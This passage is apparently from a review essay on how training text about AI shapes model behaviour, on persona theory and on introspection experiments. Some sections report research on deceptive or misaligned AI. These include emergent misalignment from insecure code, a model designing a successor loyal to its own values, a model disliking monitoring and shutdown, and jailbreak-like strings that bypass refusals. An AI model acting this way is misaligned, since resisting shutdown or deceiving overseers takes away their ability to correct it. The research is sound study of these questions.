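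Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The model might have aimed to trick the user, or it might only have recognised that the code was a trick, as an honest reviewer would. Chalmers's problem with the earthquake arises here in practice, since the same words could express a goal or a belief. If removing them from the activations stopped the model from writing malicious code but left it able to recognise such code in someone else's program, that would be some evidence that they expressed a goal.

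## How training text about AI shapes what models say and do

A model that writes malicious code has trained on plenty of text about malicious programmers and plenty about AI, including stories in which computers turn on their crews and papers by researchers who worry that AI systems will deceive people. If models learn how an AI behaves from text about AI, people who ascribe dangerous goals to AI may help bring about the behaviour they describe. Researchers can test this by changing the text about AI that a model trains on while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

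### Four models with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or that portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a bad light. This removed about 9% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest.

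The other two models trained on unfiltered text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. In one set, an AI facing a high-stakes choice acts against the interests of the people responsible for it, which researchers call misaligned behaviour, while in the other it makes the aligned choice. Documents in both sets explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

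The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is an AI designing its successor. It can build a successor that shares the developers' goals, or one that only appears to follow the developers while staying loyal to the AI's own values. Every misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by keeping it from being shut down. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the extra documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect spread to new situations.

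| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it was almost as large in situations the documents didn't cover. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect in the situations they covered and none in others. Their effect was much larger when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining. This raised the rate of misaligned choices to between 67% and 74%, and to at least 60% in situations the documents didn't cover.

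The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is harder to interpret. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%, and this tendency may have pushed the unfiltered model's score towards 50%. Position bias can't explain scores of 9% or 74%, which require a model to respond to the content of the options. The researchers also trained each version only once, because training is expensive, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary by chance.

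### Results after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The model with extra documents about aligned AI still did best, but the model with extra documents about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. When the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", its rate of misaligned choices was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

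This goes against the simple idea that a model adopts whatever behaviour its training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model whose early training text includes plenty of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. However, when the researchers added the same kind of document late in pretraining, the finished models made misaligned choices about 45% of the time, more than the unfiltered model. So the timing of the text mattered as well as its subject, and nobody has a tested explanation of why.

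The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These novels worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because too much of a novel is about other characters and events. The documents may also have worked so well because they resembled the test. On general personality questionnaires, the models trained on different text hardly differed in traits such as openness and extraversion.

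### What the two-choice scenarios measure

In these scenarios, a model that has had no post-training chooses an action by completing a text about an AI. Tice and colleagues say the test measures how the model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave. A novelist can predict that HAL will refuse to open the doors without personally wanting to lock anyone out. Similarly, a model that picks the misaligned action may have learned only what AIs in stories do.

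Results after post-training give some further evidence that the text affected expectations about AI in particular. In situations without matching documents, adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 29% to 39%. For the filtered model, which had trained on little text about AI, the rate rose only from 25% to 26%.

If software puts the model in the assistant's place and carries out whatever the model predicts the assistant would do, the model's predictions become the assistant's behaviour. A prediction that the assistant will copy itself to another server then results in a copy on another server, whether or not the model wanted this. But choosing a letter in a one-paragraph scenario is very different from carrying out a plan over several hours, and the models in this experiment were too weak for the researchers to test the latter.

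### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of why text about AI would have such effects. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they believe and want. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training a model to give a certain reply also makes it more likely to write other things that a character who gives that reply would say.

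This account explains an otherwise strange finding called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Someone who secretly puts holes in a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code, so that writing it was only following instructions. This is good evidence for the account because the model learned to write the same code in both cases, and only what the code implied about its author differed.

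Training a model on plain statements about how an AI behaves can also lead the model to behave that way. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when there were signs that it was being evaluated.

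Studies of models' activations also provide evidence. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that controlled emergent misalignment, and the same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in activations that separates the helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. This direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals.

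Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", then apologised and said it was true. Some meaningless strings of text make models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues explain such cases as faults in the simulation of a character, just as a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know the right temperature.

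This explanation could excuse any failure of the theory unless researchers can test it separately. They could ask the model for a story in which a maths teacher does the same sum. If the teacher gets it right, the model has the ability, and something about the Assistant must explain the mistake.

Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues' experiment as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but only the documents added late had that effect. The persona selection model makes the larger effect of documents about aligned AI unsurprising, but it didn't predict that early documents about misaligned AI would make the finished assistant less malign.

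### How much the Assistant explains

Even if post-training selects a character, that character may not explain everything the model does. At one extreme is what Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view, after a shapeless monster in horror fiction. On this view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves them. At the other extreme is the view that the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. An intermediate view is that training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run.

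They illustrate this middle view with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to simulating Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened there, so he isn't lying when he says "I don't know". Yet the model as a whole has the information and withholds it. Whether "it doesn't know" is true depends on whether "it" refers to the model or to Bob.

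One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, formatted as the user's, that promised a task the model favours if a coin landed heads and one it strongly disfavours if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's text after "it came up". It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the model before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The underlying model might now share the Assistant's preferences, or post-training might have made it predict that things generally turn out as the Assistant would like. They don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

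### Text about machine consciousness

In 2022, a Google engineer published conversations in which the company's model LaMDA said that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) gives these claims little weight because a model may make them only because it trained on human text about consciousness. Shevlin distrusts a model's reports of happiness for the same reason. As a better test, the paper suggests checking whether a model trained on no text about consciousness can still describe features of it.

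The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained falls well short of this. Their filter removed text about AI, but the model could still learn to write "I feel sad" from people's diaries and novels, and the researchers measured its choices, not how it described itself. Since they have released their models, others could ask each one whether it has feelings. A difference between the filtered and unfiltered models' answers would show that text about AI affects them. Without a difference, the models might still have learned their answers from people writing about themselves.

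Other researchers have added claims of consciousness instead of removing them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a model on just 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then expressed dislike of being monitored and shut down, and said that it wanted autonomy and deserved moral consideration. The persona selection model would predict this, since characters who say they are conscious usually mind being switched off. The result is not evidence about whether the model was conscious, because the researchers chose the claim and could have trained the model to make the opposite one.

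Developers often train models to deny having preferences or experiences. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examines such denials in 115 models. Each model is asked about its preferences, invited to write freely, and then given a questionnaire about its experience. The aim is to find conflicts between what a model says about itself and what it writes when unconstrained. The paper argues that if training makes a model deny having preferences, which researchers can test, people have less reason to trust what it says about its intentions. This is a reasonable worry, but a model's free writing is no more reliable a report than its denials, because both come from training on human text.

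Marks and colleagues add that training a model to deny moral status could backfire. The model might come to simulate an Assistant that believes it has moral status and has to hide this. Training meant only to change what the model says about its moral status would then have produced a character that is willing to lie.

Researchers can also change a model's self-description without changing its training text. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) applies the subtraction that Marks and Tegmark used to find their truth direction to texts in which a model affirms or denies that it is conscious. It then adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. If this makes the model say "I am conscious", the sentence depends on an internal state. But the researchers identified that state by what the texts claim, so it may represent a character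 who claims to be conscious and have nothing to do with whether the model is conscious.

### Which entity would have the attitudes

When Chua's model outputs "I don't want to be shut down", the desire, if there is one, might belong to the weights, the conversation or the character. Shanahan suggested treating a chatbot as a character that the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin observe that this can seem to leave no one who could have the beliefs and desires, since the model is very unlike a person and the characters don't last. Shanahan has since suggested that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context.

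Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He prefers to identify it with the whole thread of a conversation, partly because he rules out the alternatives. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract set of weights that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves differently in different ones. He also rejects any particular computer, because a company may process a user's first message in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine also handles other people's conversations. The virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation on any hardware, avoids these problems. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, and the thread can survive the switch.

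Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this focuses on the machinery and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. But whether a belief about the user's travel plans lasts from one message to the next seems to depend partly on the machinery.

Beckmann and Butlin think switching models ends one mind and begins another. Their example is another couplet whose rhyme Claude planned. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the planned last word was "rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", the start of the second line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

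Beckmann and Butlin use the same example against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the persisting chatbot an illusion because only the transcript and similar weights connect one step of the computation to the next. They reply that self-attention also draws on vectors stored from earlier tokens, including those that encode the planned rhyme. This reply only partly succeeds, because they acknowledge that when a conversation moves to another server, the software usually recomputes these vectors from the transcript with the same weights, the two things Birch mentioned. The example does show that the transcript alone doesn't determine the plan.

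Birch compares the chatbot to a character such as Frodo Baggins, with no persisting entity behind it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* calls this comparison a category error. The chatbot clearly differs from Frodo in at least one way, since a user can ask it a question that no author anticipated and get an answer.

Beckmann and Butlin's own contribution is to take personas seriously as candidates. They discuss a persona nicknamed "Aura", which says it is conscious and tends to appear in long conversations about the model's inner life. As such a conversation continues, the activations drift away from the assistant's end of the direction described earlier. When researchers held them near that end, the Aura-like behaviour stopped. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the vectors that the model, Qwen 3 32B, had stored for its own replies in a finished Aura conversation, leaving the text unchanged.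 Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model". They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it shows that a self-description can depend on a stored internal state as well as on the words in the transcript.

One could therefore say that a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes, or that Aura is a single mind that appears in every conversation with that persona. If a user loses her account and later gets the same model to adopt the same persona, it is natural to say she has found Aura again. But on this second view, if two users told Aura opposite things about the same event, Aura would believe both. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can reach different estimates about the same patient in separate conversations, which raises a similar difficulty for ascribing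 those estimates to the model.

The evidence so far suggests that the answer may differ for desires and beliefs. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in activations that reflects which tasks a model prefers. For the ordinary assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but for an "evil" persona it was strongly active for the phishing email, so the preference seems to belong to the persona. The evidence about beliefs is less clear. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing a historical figure mostly keeps its own representation of what is true, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth can also change with the persona.

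### Installing a disposition or only the words

From the sentence about Pangolin, the model learned not only to repeat that Pangolin responds in German but also to write in German when it played Pangolin. The public statement came first, and training on it made it true, as when McGeer's speaker acts bravely because she has said she is brave.

Training text can also supply words about a goal without giving the model that goal. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from the writing about AI risk in its training text. The rest of its answer was ordinary and helpful, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training had given Claude any such goal.

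Most of the self-descriptions in these experiments could be of either kind. To test whether Chua's model is disposed to avoid shutdown, researchers could give it a long task in which it can edit the script that will stop it, without mentioning consciousness or feelings. They would need to compare it with a model trained on 600 answers about something else. If only the first model edited the script, even when this slowed its work, the training would have changed the model's behaviour as well as its words. For a dispositionalist, this would go some way towards making "it doesn't want to be shut down" true. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that produces both the sentence and the editing.

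Role play is the clearest case of models talking alike but being disposed to act differently. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant asked to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, talks like him but still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply complies with them. A user who only chatted with the two about their plans for the world might not be able to tell them apart.

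Six hundred training examples might give a model a real tendency to resist being switched off, and so make a false ascription of desire true. They would not change the evidence that the model is conscious, because on most views no disposition to act is enough to make a claim to be conscious true.

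## Whether self-reports are caused by the states they describe

Chua and colleagues got a model to say that it was conscious by training it on 600 answers, so a model's statements about itself may result entirely from its training rather than from its current state. People's statements about themselves are open to a similar doubt, which psychologists and philosophers debated long before chatbots existed. Researchers who test models for introspection have borrowed many arguments from that debate.

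### How people know their own minds

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give confident but mistaken reasons for what they do. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to favour the pair furthest to the right, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases come up with a plausible cause for their choice rather than observing the real one, and that a stranger could come up with one just as well.

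The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn their own thoughts in much the same way as they learn other people's. For example, a man who has opened the fridge for the third time in an hour may infer that he is bored, and his wife may infer it from the same evidence. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, describes this view as interpretation turned inward, and points out that nobody can check a report of human introspection against anything outside the speaker's head. Language models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can read and change their activations.

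People can also be right about their own beliefs without interpreting themselves or looking inward. Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks us whether we believe something, we normally think about the thing itself. If a friend asks Priya whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, and if she concludes that it will, she answers "Yes, I believe so." Philosophers call this procedure transparent because one looks through the question about one's mind to a question about the world. Alex Byrne has developed a theory of self-knowledge from it. The procedure gives Priya the right answer because her conclusion about the rain is the belief her friend asked about. She can answer without observing any belief, as long as she knows what "believe" means.

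A language model could do the same. When asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it could answer whether Canberra is the capital and put "I believe" in front. If the state that produces this answer also guides the model when it books travel, the self-ascription is correct and depends on the right state, even though the model cannot inspect its own activations.

This procedure only works when thinking about the world settles the question. The shoppers couldn't have discovered why they chose the right-hand pair by examining the stockings. Similarly, a model can't find out why it refused to write a rental reference by thinking about the landlord, and thinking about Canberra won't reveal whether it is stating a belief or speaking for a character. The procedure also has trouble with desires. A model asked whether it wants to help could consider whether helping is a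 good thing, but it would get the answer "yes" from almost any text it has read, whatever it was disposed to do.

### Four conditions for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. Two of these are that the description is accurate and that it is grounded, meaning that it causally depends on the state and so tracks it. If a transformer model says it is a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so, the statement is accurate but not grounded.

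Lindsey's third condition, internality, is that the state must not influence the report through text the model has already written. A model that has written three paragraphs about the sea might notice from the text that something is making it write about the sea, but a reader would notice this too.

Lindsey's remaining condition, metacognitive representation, requires a model to have an internal representation of its thought *as* a thought it is having. Suppose researchers push its activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The question alone could lead it to begin "I am thinking about", and the push then supplies the last word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found metacognitive representations directly. A transparent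 self-ascription such as "I believe Canberra is the capital" doesn't need them, so it could meet the other three conditions and fail this one.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main method is concept injection, in which researchers put a known concept into a model's activations and see whether the model reports it. To get a vector for "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", saved the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average for other words. He then explained to the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he changed the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered it:

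h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the concept vector, and α is the injection strength. The model doesn't detect the injection if α is too low, and just writes about dust or produces nonsense if α is too high.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model made sense throughout, named the right concept, and said that it detected a thought before it mentioned the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written a strange word could infer from it that something is wrong. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, compared its current state to its "typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that the word was odd.

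With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and neither did the other released Claude models. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often raised false alarms. Models without post-training also did, and they named the right concept no more often than they raised a false alarm.

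To test whether the injected vectors simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The model didn't say "yes" any more often. The injection might also have made the model more likely to write about dust, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought about it. Lindsey therefore invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of trials.

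The model does much worse when nobody tells it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the proportion of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He warns that the experiment confirms only that the model detected the concept and named it. Opus 4.1 may be making it up when it adds that the thought feels as if someone had turned on a light in a dark room.

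Another experiment tested something closer to an intention. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own and intended. Its self-report therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the transcript. But the report that it had intended the word was still false, because Lindsey had written the word in both cases. The model was as wrong about the cause as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were.

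### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with two large models whose weights are public, using 821 concepts. They counted detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, whereas Lindsey required both. The rates varied with the layer, so the table gives the lowest and highest.

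| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | not counted separately | about 20% at best | 0 of 100 |
| Other released Claude models | not counted separately | lower | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete things. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses would probably have been related to them, such as "cake" for "bread".

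Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model detects that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. The injection continues while the model writes its answer and makes the right word more likely, so the model sometimes names the concept correctly. Correct names came later in the answers than wrong ones, and when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it named the concept much less often. In a further test, they made the model write the concept word before they asked the question, which helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald compare their account with Nisbett and Wilson's, since the model detects something and then makes up the details.

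If they are right, the report "I detect an injected thought" depends on an internal change in the way Lindsey wanted, but "it's about bread" is more like his example of "love". They couldn't test the Claude models, so their experiments don't show whether this also applies to those models.

Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, injections made the models as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that they had. At one of Qwen's better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected its own injections more often than this at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is real. The models may also register some injections that they don't report. Even in trials where a model answered "no", the ratio of the probability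 of "yes" to that of "no" in its middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) test whether a model that detects an injection can tell that someone has changed its activations or only that something is odd. Lindsey's design can't separate these abilities, because the model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials in which he has altered them. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

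Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The researchers then asked the models whether their prompt had been altered, their activations had been altered, or neither. Llama did little better than guessing, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had been altered.

These results show that the models can't tell where a disturbance came from, but they may still detect that there is one. Someone can correctly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether the cause is her medication or the boat she is on. The obsessive prompt also changes the model's activations, so the model may have had something unusual to notice. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They object to the stronger claim that the reports track alterations to the activations in particular.

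### The route from a change to a report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces how an injection leads to a report. The researchers gave three small open models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so it couldn't depend on anything the model had already written.

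On average, the models named the right position in 44–66% of trials, whereas guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the models would probably do worse with arbitrary concepts. Some versions of the task also produced many false alarms. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

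Each layer's self-attention consists of several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. Zou and colleagues copied heads' outputs from a trial with an injection into one without, and the reverse, and found two groups of heads that affected the answer. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" helped determine which position it reported.

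When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models reported the position of the router heads' injection in 38–40% of trials and that of the gate heads' injection in 3–5%. But when the gate heads behaved as they would without an injection, the models reported far fewer positions, even if the router heads carried the information. This may help explain how a model can contain information about a change and still report no change.

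Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They argue that detecting an internal change meets Lindsey's conditions for introspection if the report is grounded and internal and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their models do seem to need a separate step that affects whether they report a change at all.

Singh and colleagues would also require second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another, for example that it came from a guess. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is longer than some threshold. The rule is accurate, and its output depends on the right internal change, but it doesn't represent anything about its own states. A gate and a router could be a more complicated version of this rule. To show otherwise, researchers would have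 to find the second-order state and change it separately from the state it represents.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that an injection is easy to locate from a model's activations. They made an injection in one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B read them, then asked the model which sentence it was in. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe on the activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, which is the chance rate. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

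The probe could locate some injections even in untrained networks with random weights. With a strong injection, it was right 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. The design of a transformer is therefore enough to carry a trace of the injection forward, and a trained model may only need to learn to use this trace. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same trace, but it does suggest that locating an injection is a modest achievement. A model that does it well may have no comparable access to its reasons for a refusal, which could be spread across many layers.

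### Whether a model has information that an observer lacks

When researchers inject a concept without changing the prompt, an observer can't infer it from the text, but an observer might well infer a state that arises naturally. Singh and colleagues show how much this difference matters in their other set of experiments.

Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences about good and bad conduct, each with a label that they calculated from the model's own activations. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels for new sentences, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations. But the labels largely matched whether the conduct was wrong, which the model could have judged from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues removed this match by shuffling the original moral labels before training the probe that produced the new labels. The new labels still described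 the model's activations, but the model predicted them hardly better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

Ji-An's group had also used labels based on the main ways the activations varied. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the tokens' initial vectors, which the model had not yet processed in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

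They used the same control on a study of belief by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicted something the model had learned in training, for example by giving evidence that Rome was the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B predicted the level for its original belief correctly 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The model's success is therefore no evidence that its predictions depended on its belief, although the classifier's success doesn't prove that the model relied on the names alone.

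Siyuan Song and colleagues propose that a model's report about itself shows privileged access only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. In their tests of what models know about language, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models did, but this was mostly because similar models predict each other well.

Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier reported a positive result by a comparable standard. After training, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour did. This is good evidence that the first model used information that the examples didn't supply. As Binder's group acknowledged, however, the first model might have made its predictions by simulating the task. It could then predict its choice without representing anything about how it chooses, just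 as a person can say what they believe about the weather by looking at the sky.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in models given no special training. In some tasks, a model had to predict, for example, the fourth word of its own reply, or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. In others, it had to tell which of several similar questions had led to its answer, or guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This comparison is easier to pass than Binder's because the other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour they had to predict.

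Their result for dilemmas also has a transparent explanation. When GPT-5.2 had to predict its eventual choice without writing any reasoning, its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. In Qwen3 32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text. Copying this attention pattern into an ordinary run produced 23.9% of the shift between the immediate answer and the prediction. They suggest that the wider attention makes the model analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model predicts its choice by further analyzing the dilemma rather than by examining itself.

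Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly drawn weights, so common sense about what most people prefer would not reveal the weights. The models could still report them fairly accurately. But a model might do this without examining how it is choosing. Training may have stored the fact that noise, for example, matters a lot in these choices, and the model could recall this as it recalls facts about anyone else.

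Some researchers think introspection doesn't require privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process connects it to the state it describes. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model might write a paragraph and correctly infer from how wild it is that its temperature is high. This counts as introspection under their definition because the setting caused the paragraph and the paragraph caused the report. Song and colleagues object that anyone who read the paragraph could have reached the same conclusion.

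The lighter notion is enough for a self-ascription to track a state, since the report would have been different at a lower temperature. But people who want to rely on a model's reports of its intentions usually need more than this, because they hope to learn something that the model's text doesn't already reveal.

### Training a model to report its own states

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended Plunkett's experiment to see what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100. The value of an option x was

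U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight for the i-th attribute and the fraction says how far up its range the option lies. To take an example with only two attributes, suppose Samsa gives noise a weight of −80 and capacity a weight of 40. A large machine halfway up the range for noise and nine tenths of the way up for capacity scores −40 + 36, or −4. A quiet, small one at one tenth and three tenths scores −8 + 12, or 4, so the model should choose it.

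In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, a question they never trained it on. The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices fitted the hidden weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights that its choices revealed. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

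Atkinson and colleagues suspected that training had moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports could use them. They tested this on a smaller model that chose well but reported badly. When they restricted training to its first 10 to 20 layers, its reports improved markedly.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. When the researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts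 to recover the same share of the effect.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a self-report and the behaviour it describes can have a common cause inside a model. However, the scores overlapped too much to classify a single model with confidence, so the evidence is about groups of models. An accurate model with a low score might be getting its answers right in some other way. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator".

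Researchers call that other route causal bypass. A model bypasses a state if its report relies on something correlated with the state instead of the state itself. For example, a girl bypasses her hunger if she says she is hungry because everyone else at the table just said they were, although she will often be right.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied this with very simple states, such as the activation of a single neuron, because researchers can measure these exactly and set them to any value. They trained models to report a neuron's activation at a particular token, then tested the reports first on values that arose naturally from new text and then on random values substituted for the natural ones. A model that reads the neuron should pass both tests. One that infers the value from the text should pass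 only the first, and one that just detects interference should pass only the second.

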